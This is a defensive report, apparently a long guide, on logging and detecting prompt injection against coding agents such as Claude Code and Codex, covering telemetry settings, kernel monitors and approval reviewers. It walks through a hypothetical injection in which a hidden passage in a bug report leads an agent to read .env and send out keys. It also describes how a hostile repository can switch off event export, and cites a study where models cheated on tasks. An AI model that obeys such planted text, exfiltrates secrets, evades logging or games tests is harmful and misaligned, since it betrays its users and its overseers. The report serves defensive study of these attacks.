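Even with the tool content setting on, Claude Code records a tool's output only when the call succeeds. This leaves out some material that an investigator of prompt injection would want. In 0DIN's demonstration, an error message misled the agent. The tool details setting adds an error message to the event, but a company should test how much of a failed command's output that message includes before relying on it.

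Claude Code also records no output when the agent reads an image or a PDF. In the Ghostcommit attack, the trace would show that the agent opened the image but not what was in it. Before version 2.1.283, Claude Code also left out results from MCP tools and the web.

Raw API bodies should fill most of these gaps, because they contain the whole conversation as the model received it. They also include the tool descriptions, where Microsoft's hypothetical attacker put the instruction about unpaid invoices. But since every request repeats the whole conversation, a long session soon passes 60 KB. The complete version goes into files on the developer's machine, and the company needs a separate program to collect them.

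Claude Code removes the model's private reasoning from the data it exports, whatever the settings. This limits what anyone can learn about why an agent followed injected instructions.

The other gap concerns permissions. When nobody had to answer a prompt, `tool_decision` usually records the source as "config". Anthropic says this can mean a rule in the project's settings, a rule in the developer's own settings, company policy, a command-line option, the current permission mode, an approval from earlier in the session, or a tool that is always safe. The event doesn't record which one applied. Claude Code also uses this label when the permission request itself fails, and presumably when auto mode approves a command.

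After an attack like Novee's on Claude Code, the events would be marked "config", and the analyst would have to find that day's settings to work out which approval allowed the attack.

### Ines's session in the log

Suppose Ines has signed in with a Claude account, auto mode is on, and her company exports events and traces. "Full content" means every setting in the table above is on. Claude Code would also send an event with token counts for each model request between the steps.

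| Step | Default settings | Full content |
|---|---|---|
| Ines asks for a fix | `user_prompt` with the length of the request | Her words |
| Agent fetches the bug report | `tool_decision`: Bash, accepted, config. `tool_result`: Bash, success, sizes | The command and the whole report, including the hidden passage |
| Agent reads the code and tests | The same two events for each file, with the tool name Read | File paths and contents |
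| Agent reads .env | The same two events, with a small result | The path, the database password and the payment key |
| Agent sends the keys out | The same two events, with the tool name Bash | The command, the outside address and the server's reply |
| Agent fixes the code and runs the tests | Events for Edit and Bash | The changed code and the test results |
| Agent reports to Ines | `assistant_response` with the length of the reply | The reply |

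The middle column could describe any bug fix, so an analyst can't tell from it that the agent opened a file of secrets or that the last request went outside the company. But it includes exact times. If a network log shows a connection to an unknown address at 09:14:31, the analyst can see that Ines's agent was running a shell command at that moment and is a likely cause.

The right-hand column gives the attack from start to finish. It also gives the database password to everybody who can read the log.

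### Whose name is on the event

Claude Code's events are recorded under Ines's name, like the operating system's logs. But they come from the harness, so they at least show that the agent made the tool call.

When a developer uses a Claude account, each event includes their email address, account identifiers and organisation. These details don't provide the distinct agent identity that the six agencies recommend.

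When a company connects Claude Code with an API key, or through Amazon Bedrock (Amazon's service for running AI models) or Google's and Microsoft's equivalents, events don't include the user's name. They identify only the session and the installation. An analyst would see that a copy of Claude Code had opened .env, but would have to find out who was using that copy.

Companies can add the developer's name to events with the `OTEL_RESOURCE_ATTRIBUTES` setting, which an administrator has to fill in separately for each user. A more robust option is Anthropic's gateway, which takes the identity from the company's login system and ignores user names set by hand. Events from before the developer signs in still lack that identity.

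Requests are harder to trace to an employee when many people share an agent. When people call on Claude in a Slack channel, it works under one identity for the whole organisation, and Anthropic warns against using the user fields to find out who asked. Similarly, Anthropic explains that when a company builds an application on Claude Code, the events record the application's credential and not the employee behind the request, unless the application adds that employee to each call. Without this, the log couldn't show which employee had used a shared agent's permissions to do something they weren't allowed to do themselves, known as a confused deputy attack.

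Events don't name the repository by default either. Another setting adds it from version 2.1.269.

### Who can redirect the export or switch it off

Administrators can lock the telemetry configuration through managed settings, which override the developer's own. Once they set the address of the company's collector (the server that receives the data), Claude Code removes any other address the developer has entered. Before version 2.1.217, a developer could still send one kind of data elsewhere.

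Even if an administrator fixes the address, Claude Code may not send anything, because metrics, events and traces each have a selector that turns export on or off. If the administrator leaves a selector out of the managed settings, a developer can set it to "none" or have the events printed in the terminal.

More worryingly, a repository can also turn a selector off. Claude Code ignores a project's settings file if it would start the export, redirect it or record content, but Anthropic says the file can still disable a selector. A hostile project could therefore stop the export of events about itself. Setting all three selectors in managed settings prevents this. The sample configuration in Anthropic's reference sets the selectors for metrics and events but not the one for traces, so a company that copies it and later adds tracing should set that one in managed settings too.

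A company can check that machines follow the policy by collecting `managed_settings_resolved`, an event that shows where each session got its managed settings. An optional digest lets administrators see which machines have identical policies. A machine that isn't exporting events won't send this one, so administrators also need a list of the machines that should be exporting.

Records can also go missing by accident. If the collector is unreachable, an agent built on Claude Code keeps working and drops the data, and it gives an error message only if the company has turned that on. If the process is killed, it loses any events it hasn't yet sent, normally up to five seconds' worth. Those could include the event for a command that sent out a key.

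Coverage also varies between Anthropic's products. Settings on a laptop don't apply to sessions in Anthropic's cloud, which need their own configuration. Sessions in the desktop app's Code tab use the managed settings but report under a different service name, so a dashboard that filters on "claude-code" won't show them.

### Codex and GitHub Copilot

Codex produces a similar set of events for prompts, decisions and tool results. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says Codex withholds prompt text by default. Tool result events, however, include a snippet of the output. OpenAI advises companies to treat tool arguments and outputs as sensitive and to redact them on arrival. Owen Lin's notes on a change to Codex's code describe the log export as "intentionally content-rich" because OpenAI's own security staff use it. A company that turns on the export should therefore expect the logs to contain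 some content from the first day, possibly including part of a file like .env.

Codex has two advantages for an investigator. According to *Codex CLI Observability* (Vaughan, 2026), the event that opens a session lists its approval policy, sandbox settings and connected MCP servers. Even if the log attributes a later decision only to configuration, the analyst knows which policy was in force. Codex can also log the decisions of its network proxy, a program that checks outgoing traffic against a list of permitted sites. If Ines had used Codex with the proxy on, the log would probably contain a decision about the outside address, separate from the command that tried to reach it.

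Codex turns off network access for commands by default, which would have stopped step 4 unless somebody approved it. OpenAI warns that this restriction can also stop telemetry, because a command-line session without network access can't reach the company's collector, so administrators have to permit that address. In April 2026, Vaughan found that Codex also sent no telemetry when another program used it as an MCP server.

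According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, a repository can't change Codex's telemetry export, because Codex ignores telemetry settings in a project's configuration file and prints a warning. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. Its example puts telemetry among the defaults, so developers can change those settings until Codex restores them at the next start. If Codex can't download the requirements from OpenAI's service and has no valid copy, it runs without that layer.

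GitHub announced in *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI* (July 2026) that administrators can set the telemetry collector's address and login details. They can also decide whether Copilot records prompts, responses and tool content, and whether developers may change that choice. The administrators' settings always take precedence.

| Agent | Text in exported events | Who can change the export | Other records |
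|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | None by default; separate settings for prompts, replies, tool details and tool output | Developers and repositories can turn off any selector the administrator hasn't locked | Transcript on the machine, 30 days by default |
| Codex | Prompts withheld by default; tool results include an output snippet | Developers can change managed defaults during a session; repositories can't | Compliance API, up to 30 days |
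| GitHub Copilot | Administrators decide | Managed values override developers' settings | Session log linked from the cloud agent's changes |

The columns are also useful questions to put to the maker of any other agent, such as Cursor, before relying on its logs.

### Records that the vendor keeps

A company can also download records of Codex use from OpenAI through the Compliance API in the table. These records don't depend on settings on the developer's machine, so a developer or a hostile repository can't switch them off there. OpenAI's *Governance* lists their contents as prompts, responses, the user, the time, the model and the number of tokens. The list doesn't mention the commands that the agent ran, so a company would still want the event export for those.

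The files arrive within minutes, and OpenAI describes them as immutable. But OpenAI keeps them for only 30 days and can't recover deleted data, so a company that might need older records has to download everything continuously.

These exports cover only people who sign in to Codex through ChatGPT, not developers who use an API key. OpenAI closes this gap for its own staff by requiring them to sign in through the company's ChatGPT workspace. It also turns on prompt text in the event export, though it advises customers to leave this off unless their policies explicitly allow it.

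A company can't fully check whether the vendor's records are complete. In February 2026, some of the audit logs for OpenAI's API stopped recording because of a missing configuration value. These logs are a different product from the Codex logs. OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of records and found out when a customer reported the problem.

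## What can the operating system and the network record independently?

The events that Claude Code and Codex export all come from the harness, so they cover only activity the harness can detect. The operating system can detect more, because a program normally has to make a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. Security software can log these requests, known as system calls, whether or not the agent reports them.

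### What the harness leaves out

Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, recorded Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at this level for the security company Sysdig. In one session, an agent ran five shell commands in ten seconds, one per loop, and the developer saw a single reply. The kernel logged 64 program launches, while the harness would have recorded about five tool calls. The launched programs don't send their own telemetry to the company, because Claude Code doesn't pass its telemetry settings on to them.

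Commands can also run before the model has received anything. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* (Levine, Lejeail and Mooney) describes a malicious skill (a package of instructions for Claude Code) that Datadog's researchers found in circulation and tested. While preparing the text for the model, Claude Code ran commands in the skill that sent the developer's GitHub token to the attacker. The model then refused to follow the skill, so anyone who read only its input and output would wrongly conclude that the attack had failed.

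Even when the harness logs a command, a slightly different one may have run. On Windows, a command passes through several programs before it runs, and any of them can drop quotation marks, merge backslashes or cut off the end. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 261 sessions from six developers at one company. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the commands at risk, such as those with doubled backslashes or at least 1,000 characters. These changed commands made up just under 3% of all Bash commands. When the tool changed backslashes, the wrong command ran without any reported error about four times in five. On Linux, the study found no changes with Claude Code or Codex. The changes are accidental, but they mean that an investigator on Windows can't treat a logged command as proof of what ran.

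The harness's reports could also be false. A hostile program that the agent starts has the same rights as the harness, so it could change the harness's settings or replace it with a version that sends false events. Hernández and Lo Prete similarly note that the agents' built-in sandboxes can't protect against a threat with the same rights. A monitor in the kernel is safer unless the attacker gains administrator rights, which is easier on laptops where the developers are administrators.

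### Process trees, files and connections

Endpoint security software records which program started which in a process tree. In Ines's session, the tree would have Claude Code at the top, a shell below it, and the program that sent the keys out below the shell. The agent and the developer share an account, but the tree helps distinguish them because a request from a program below Claude Code probably came from the agent.

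The software first has to recognise the agent, and agents run in different ways. Codex is its own program, while Gemini CLI runs inside Node.js, which many unrelated programs also use. Hernández and Lo Prete had to work out the file paths and process ancestry of each agent separately. Microsoft's endpoint product, Defender, now recognises agents too. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) reports that a preview version finds more than 20 kinds of local agent on managed Windows and macOS devices, and that its alerts include the process tree and details of the agent's session.

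A Sophos rule blocked PowerShell, a Windows command program, as it decrypted data saved by a browser, which is a common way to steal passwords. The tree led back through a shell and two other programs to Claude Code, which was using a browser automation add-on. Without the tree, an analyst would have seen only the decryption. Sophos considers the activity almost certainly harmless.

File records would show that Claude Code, or a program it started, opened .env. Programs read files so often that endpoint software may not log every read, so a company should check whether its own software logs reads of sensitive files. Sysdig's rules cover these reads and also raise an alert when an unrelated program touches the folders where agents keep their tokens and session data.

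Endpoint software can also log which program made each network connection, along with the destination and time. A firewall on the company's network would show Ines's laptop contacting the outside address, but not which program was responsible. If the request was encrypted, neither record would contain the stolen keys.

### The same records, two explanations

In July 2026, Elastic investigated a Mac on which shells running under Claude Code had sent a user name and password to a temporary web address, opened a tunnel that made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet, and installed background jobs to keep the tunnel running. Elastic had process, file and network records, but these were consistent with both an intrusion and a developer asking the agent to set up remote access to a dashboard on that laptop.

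System records don't include the developer's request, which would probably have settled the matter. They also can't show the injection itself, which takes effect inside the model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, call this the semantic gap. A system log entry for a deleted file looks the same whether the user wanted the file deleted or instructions in a poisoned document led the agent to delete it.

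They compared types of records against six questions an auditor would ask: where a risk entered, how it developed, whether it persisted, whether it spread to other agents, why the agent acted, and what harm resulted. By their assessment, an auditor could partly answer three of these from ordinary logs and all six from traces, but could fully answer all six only from records in their own format. That result is less impressive because they chose the questions.

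Another approach is to make the model state its purpose and then check it. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that rejects a shell command unless the model declares the type of action and gives a reason. The harness compares the project's files before and after each command, and flags any command that was declared read-only but changed something. In tests with tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating, two models cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs. The models' stated reasons revealed the cheating in 44 of those runs. The file comparison contradicted the model's declaration in only 3 runs, all among the same 44, so it exposed no additional cheating, partly because the models mostly cheated with editing tools, which didn't require a declared type.

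A model that has followed an injection may not reveal it in this way. Ines's agent could honestly have declared that it was sending the project's settings "as part of the diagnosis", because that was the reason given in the hidden passage.

### AgentSight: matching actions to the model's replies

AgentSight tries to close the gap from outside the harness. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, built it on eBPF, a feature of Linux that lets an administrator load small monitoring programs into the kernel. The kernel checks each one for safety before loading it, then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a program starting. An eBPF program can also attach to a function inside an ordinary application. AgentSight works in four steps:

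1. It captures the conversation with the model. This traffic is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight attaches to the functions in the encryption library that send and receive data, where the text is still readable.
2. It captures system calls that start programs, open files or make connections. To limit the volume, it keeps only those from the agent and the processes descended from it.
3. It links actions to the model's replies, using the process tree, timing and wording. An action is a likely match if it comes within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, or if a file name, address or command from the reply reappears in the system call.
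4. It gives the combined record to an LLM auditor, a second language model that judges whether the actions fit the agent's task.

For Ines's session, the combined record should contain the bug report with its hidden passage, the model's reply with the web request, and the connection that followed. It would also contain the database password, because the harness sent the contents of .env to the model.

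Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on one prompt injection. They asked an agent to build a project whose README file sent it to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent uploaded the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the auditor rated the session as an attack with high confidence. The test shows that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues do not report how many attacks it misses or how often it raises a false alarm. A company would need both figures before relying on it.

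The matching is also not as definitive as they describe it. If an agent starts a long test run and something in it makes a connection ten minutes later, the timing no longer helps. The wording doesn't help either if the address was in a script rather than in the model's reply. That leaves the process tree, which shows that the connection came from the agent's work but not which reply led to it.

### AgentLoupe: labels that stay on files

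The process tree can also fail to link activity to an agent. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a malicious script and adds it to cron, the Linux service that runs programs on a schedule. An hour later, cron runs the script, which opens a remote shell for the attacker. AgentSight filters out cron's activity because cron isn't a descendant of the agent, and the delay is far too long to match the script to the agent by time.

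AgentLoupe therefore attaches a label to whatever the agent touches:

1. It captures the model traffic in much the same way as AgentSight, recognises a new prompt by keywords, and gives it a number.
2. The kernel-side program attaches that number to the part of the agent that sent the prompt. Any process that the agent then starts inherits it.
3. When a labelled process writes to a file, AgentLoupe attaches the number to the file. A process that later opens or runs the file picks the number up, even if it has no other connection to the agent. Network connections carry the label in a similar way.
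4. AgentLoupe groups all records with the same number and passes them to an LLM auditor.

In the cron example, the script carries the number of the prompt that led to it. The scheduled process picks up the number when it runs the script, so an analyst can trace the attacker's connection back to that prompt.

Labels could spread until almost everything on the machine carried one. To limit this, AgentLoupe assigns a new number to each independent prompt and records only a reference to the old one. In its other test, one session wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md and a later session followed it. This method kept the two sessions separate but linked them through the file.

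The LLM auditor gave both attacks the highest threat level. But Bao and colleagues designed both attacks themselves, and they acknowledge that they haven't measured how often labels spread too far or go missing. They also didn't run AgentSight on these attacks, but inferred from its design that it would miss them. That inference is convincing for the cron attack, because the filter alone excludes the evidence.

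A label doesn't prove that a process used the labelled data, because a process gets the label when it opens a labelled file, even if it ignores the contents. Labels also exist only in one machine's kernel, so if the agent commits a script from a laptop and a build server runs it, the labels don't carry over to the server.

Both teams measured how much longer Claude Code took to finish its work with the monitor running:

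| Task | AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, measured by Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a project | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

Zheng and colleagues averaged three runs and Bao and colleagues averaged five, so small differences in these figures mean little. For example, compilation under AgentLoupe with labelling switched off was 0.1% faster than with no monitor. A slowdown of 8% is probably tolerable on a build server, though some developers would notice it.

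*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows files in a similar way but does not inspect the model traffic. It can link a later process to the agent but not to a particular prompt. It added 0.2% to 3.5% to the running time and reconstructed the expected chain in all 30 runs of each configuration, though every run used the same prepared scenario.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their tool doesn't record network connections and can't follow data that a program reads or writes through memory-mapped files or io_uring, two Linux methods that avoid the usual read and write calls. They also acknowledge that its file labels disappear when the machine restarts. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in kernel memory, so it presumably loses them too, and an attacker could schedule the script to run after the next restart.

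All three tools are research prototypes tested on Linux. Companies whose developers use Windows or macOS have to rely on endpoint products such as Defender, whose records don't link actions to prompts in this way.

### Records held by other services

When an agent uses a credential on another service, that service can keep its own log, which a program on the laptop normally can't alter. Cloud providers have audit logs of who read or changed which resource. A source-control service can log who downloaded or changed code, and a secret store, which hands out keys on request, can log who fetched which key.

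These logs cover only what passes through the service. Ines's agent read the payment key from a file on her laptop, so no outside service recorded the theft. If the company had kept the key in a secret store, the store's log could show that her account fetched it that morning. The payment service's log might show the key being used from an unfamiliar country, but only once the thief tried it.

They also share the operating system's problem with names. Levine and colleagues point out that a service may log an engineer's token reading customer data without recording whether the engineer or an agent made the request. They recommend recording who started the work, which agent made the request and which account the service recognised, then comparing the agent's trace with the cloud and identity logs. Without such a record, an analyst has to match the logs by time, which is guesswork if Ines and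 her agent both used the token in the same minute.

### Unmanaged laptops and vendors' clouds

Defender finds agents only on devices the company manages. If a developer runs an agent on a personal laptop, the company usually has no process tree, file records or kernel monitor there. It still has the logs of its own services, and perhaps the vendor's records if the developer signed in with a company account.

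Some companies route all model requests through a gateway, a server that checks and logs them, but an agent can bypass the gateway too. At Datadog, Levine and colleagues found agents and other applications that contacted providers such as OpenAI directly. A list of agents based on the gateway's log would have omitted these agents.

When an agent runs in a vendor's cloud, the company knows it is there, but the vendor runs the machine, so the company can install its own monitor only if the vendor allows it. GitHub lets customers install software on the Copilot cloud agent's temporary machine through a setup file in the repository, but a monitor there has to send its records elsewhere before the machine disappears. Without its own monitor, the company depends on the vendor's session log and the logs of any services the agent used. For automated build jobs, a company can avoid depending on those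 logs by running the agent on its own servers, where it can install any monitor.

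## Can an injected instruction be caught while the agent works?

Most of the records described so far reach a security team too late to prevent the theft of Ines's keys. To stop such a theft as it happens, a company can scan text before the model reads it, check each action before the harness runs it, or track where data came from and block sensitive actions that depend on untrusted text.

### Scanning what the agent reads

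A harness can run a classifier, usually a small model, on every file, web page and command output before adding it to the prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a filter. When text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the filter leaves it in place and adds a warning telling the model to be suspicious and return to what the user asked for.

The agent still receives any text the filter flags, so a false alarm does little harm, but the agent may also follow an injection that was correctly flagged. Neither of Anthropic's two accounts of auto mode gives a separate error rate for the filter.

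Scanning works best on text that looks like an attack, such as Anthropic's example of a web page that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and run a script from a hostile site. But the error message in 0DIN's demonstration only named a setup command, as many genuine error messages do, and the Ghostcommit instruction was inside an image. A classifier trained on known attacks probably does worse against people who write new ones, a weakness that Ye and colleagues suspect in the models themselves.

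Many agents may have no such filter. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 40 coding agents and confirmed an injection filter in four. They found that 13 had none and couldn't tell whether the other 23 did. Those 23 included all 13 closed-source products, so a company that buys one of these has to ask the vendor whether it has a filter.

### SkillShield: a security policy in the prompt

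A company can put security rules in the agent's standing instructions instead of using a classifier. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such rules in advance, from a collection of known attacks or from sessions in which an attack had worked. The rules must fit in 10,000 characters, so covering more kinds of attack leaves less room for each.

Six models were tested on RedCode, a benchmark of harmful tasks for coding agents. The table gives the average share of these tasks that succeeded with rules written from known attacks.

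| Protection | Harmful tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that checks each request | 42.7% |
| SkillShield, rules for all kinds of attack | 43.6% |
| SkillShield, rules for a group of related attacks | 36.2% |
| SkillShield, rules for the one kind of attack used | 14.5% |

Rules written from successful attacks did slightly better, with 40.1%, 35.4% and 10.1% in the last three rows. So the broad policy roughly matches a classifier without needing a second model. The best result requires knowing the kind of attack in advance, which is unrealistic for a developer's laptop.

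The agents refused an average of 0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks for safety reasons. Wu and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents still completed the rest. Protection against harmful commands also weakened when the attacker framed the request as part of a role for the model to play.

The study provides little evidence about Ines's case. RedCode doesn't distinguish a user's request from an instruction hidden in a project file, and Wu and colleagues make no separate claim about hidden instructions. Ines's agent would also have had to recognise that a request for diagnostic settings was an attempted theft.

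### Asking the developer

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern harmless commands, so this figure alone doesn't prove people are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

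They rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer like Ines. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. But the decline over a session fits NVIDIA's warning about developers who approve requests out of habit.

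People seem to review requests more carefully when the decision is important. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A company would probably get more from human approval by reserving it for a few important decisions.

Constant approval prompts also lead developers to switch the checks off. Anthropic found that about half of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node script, which in practice allows almost anything. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had also approved every command beginning with "python".

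### Fixed rules

A harness can also compare each action with a list. This needs no extra model call, and an attacker can't use prompt injection to get an exception.

Zhu and colleagues measured how well such rules work in six agents, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. They wrote 23 programming tasks and planted traps in the files, tools and web services the agents would use. All six agents used the same model, GLM-5.2, and there were 2,500 runs in total. The researchers counted specific harmful effects, such as a deleted file or a stolen token reaching a server, and separately checked whether the agent had completed its task.

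- A list of permitted commands cut attack success by 48.1 percentage points and the share of work completed by 1.5 points.
- A list of forbidden commands cut attack success by 40.4 points. The share of work completed rose by 5.2 points, partly because some attacks had spoiled the result by copying a signing key into a report.
- Read-only mode cut attack success from 8.3% to 0.8%, but the share of work completed fell by 34 points, mostly because the agent couldn't save its changes.
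- Marking the project as untrusted, which restricts the settings and instructions the harness accepts from it, cut attack success from 75.8% to 50.4% in four agents, with no loss of work. Gemini CLI refused to start at all.

The two command lists seem to work well for the little effort they take, though Zhu and colleagues tested each on only two tasks. The lists usually fail because a permitted command can do a forbidden thing in another way. This happened in those tests, and Meged used the same weakness against Claude Code.

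### Letting a second model decide

Zhu and colleagues also compared automatic approval of everything with review by a second model. Without review, attack success rose from 29.2% to 95.6%, and the share of work completed rose from 77.1% to 95.4%. The reviewer prevented most of the harm but also hindered some legitimate work.

Codex and Claude Code both offer a reviewer of this kind. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says Codex's reviewer handles requests that would otherwise go to the developer, such as a blocked network request or an edit outside the project. The reviewer receives the proposed action and a shortened transcript that includes tool output. After a refusal, Codex tells the agent to find a safer way or ask the developer, and it interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row. OpenAI says the action doesn't run if the review fails or times out.

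Actions that stay inside the sandbox get no review. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. If Ines had used Codex, her agent could therefore have read .env without review.

Claude Code's reviewer covers more. It checks most shell commands and web requests, but not file reads and edits inside the project. A fast first check gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower check, which reasons before it answers, then reviews whatever the first one flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of simulated data thefts that got through from 1.8% to 5.7%.

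The reviewer in Claude Code receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool output so that an injection can't reach the reviewer, and removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the reviewer to allow an action. In Ines's session, the reviewer would receive her request to fix a spreadsheet and then a command that sends .env to an unknown address, but not the stranger's comment. Anthropic gives almost the same action as an example of what the reviewer should block, whatever prompted it. With auto mode on, Ines's keys would get out only if the reviewer missed that command.

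An LLM auditor that reads hostile text can be misled by an injection. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) suggest either running the check in isolation or having the model only extract facts, with fixed rules making the decision from them. Codex's reviewer faces this risk because it reads tool output, and Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled it into approving commands.

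The vendors have published these miss rates:

| Reviewer | Test cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 1,053 prompts with a dangerous command | 86.4% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The same commands | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode, earlier test | 1,000 simulated data thefts | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode, earlier test | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Codex Auto-review | Simulated injections that run remote code, steal secrets or upload data | 0.7% |
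| Codex Auto-review | Simulated actions that went beyond the user's request | 9.7% |

The vendors used different test cases, so the table can't show which product is safer. OpenAI's 0.7% also leaves out injections that delete or tamper with data. With those included, the reviewer missed 9.8%, though OpenAI considers most of the additional cases not serious enough to block. The 17% for Claude Code comes from only about nine missed actions.

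In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The developer in 0DIN's demonstration had asked the agent to get a project running. Anthropic's default rules treat running code from outside repositories as risky, but a reviewer could easily conclude that this developer had requested it.

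Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, later attacked the reviewer for two weeks. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about the repository, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review on and 19.03% without it. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models even with no reviewer. The test is therefore strong evidence of how well these models resist known kinds of injection, but it shows very little about how much auto mode adds. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who tuned them against the current ones might do better. OpenAI had released a newer version of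 Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures.

An independent test gave a much worse result. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of risky actions in 128 server administration scenarios. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous about what the user had permitted, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use. But many of the risky changes were edits to project files, which never reach the reviewer. Such an edit can be the important step in an attack, as it was when Codex wrote an AGENTS.md file for its own second run.

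### The Purdue experiment: auditing selected actions

The reviewers in Codex and Claude Code judge one action at a time. An LLM auditor can also judge an action against the whole record of what came before it, but rereading that record for every action takes a lot of compute. At Purdue University, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) tested whether fixed rules that need little compute could choose which actions to audit (*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*).

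Some rules match a single action, such as a shell command containing certain words. Others match a sequence, such as sensitive data entering the agent's prompt and then something leaving the machine. When a rule matches, the auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reads the task and the latest records and classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run.

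A language model wrote the rules. It started from a single broad rule and revised it over five rounds, together with the auditor's instructions, using 80 runs as training material. The researchers kept a revision only if it improved this score:

J = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × C/C₀

TPR is the share of harmful runs flagged, FPR is the share of safe runs flagged, and C/C₀ is the auditing cost relative to the starting version.

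The runs came from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark in which agents do office and programming work while simulated colleagues sometimes press them to do something unsafe. Zhang and colleagues replayed published runs of four older models and kept only those where two independent labels agreed on whether the run was safe. The final test set had 149 runs, 81 unsafe and 68 safe.

| Method | Unsafe runs caught | False alarms | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
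|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Audit selected actions, starting rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Audit selected actions, revised rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

With the revised rules, the auditor used 69% fewer tokens and raised half as many false alarms, but it caught fewer unsafe runs. Auditing every action caught ten unsafe runs that the auditor missed with the revised rules. In five of them, the rules skipped the action that mattered: an upgrade of a software package, a Python call that wasn't on the keyword list, a final report that no rule covered, and two clicks in a browser. The log identified each click only by a number, so no rule could depend on what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the auditor examined the relevant action but judged it too leniently.

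The results are less impressive than the table suggests. The 5.9% represents four false alarms in 68 safe runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. On a held-out validation set of 74 runs, the same rules raised false alarms on eight of 33 safe runs, or 24.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that this set included harmless runs that repeatedly looked suspicious to the auditor, and a company's own sessions might include plenty of those.

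The catch rate includes some accidental detections. Anthropic's safety filters sometimes refused to process an audit request, usually because the record contained harmful material, but in one case because of the word "silently" in a task about taking screenshots. The researchers counted each refusal as an alarm. Of the 59 unsafe runs that the selective method caught, 14 were caught only because of a refusal. Without them, the catch rate could be as low as 55.6%.

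Zhang and colleagues also simulated two attacks on groups of cooperating agents. Both methods caught all ten attack runs in each scenario and raised no false alarms in ten harmless runs. The selective method used over 80% fewer tokens than the other. But the harmless runs included no legitimate sensitive operations, the usual cause of false alarms.

The experiment also assumes that an attacker can't change or delete the log. In the proposed design, agents send records to a separate system and can't read or edit them there. Claude Code's transcripts on a laptop don't meet this condition, but an OpenTelemetry export comes closer. The company would also have to turn on content logging so that the rules can check the text of commands.

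Even with a complete log, the auditor might not learn why an agent acted. To save tokens, the researchers shorten ordinary tool output, including web pages and command output. Ines's agent received the hidden passage as command output, so the auditor might have to judge the theft without seeing that passage. The benchmark doesn't test this, because it covers unsafe behaviour in general rather than prompt injection.

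### One attack in 10,000 sessions

Nearly all sessions in a company are harmless, whereas more than half the runs in the Purdue test were unsafe, so an alarm in a company is more likely to be false than one in the test.

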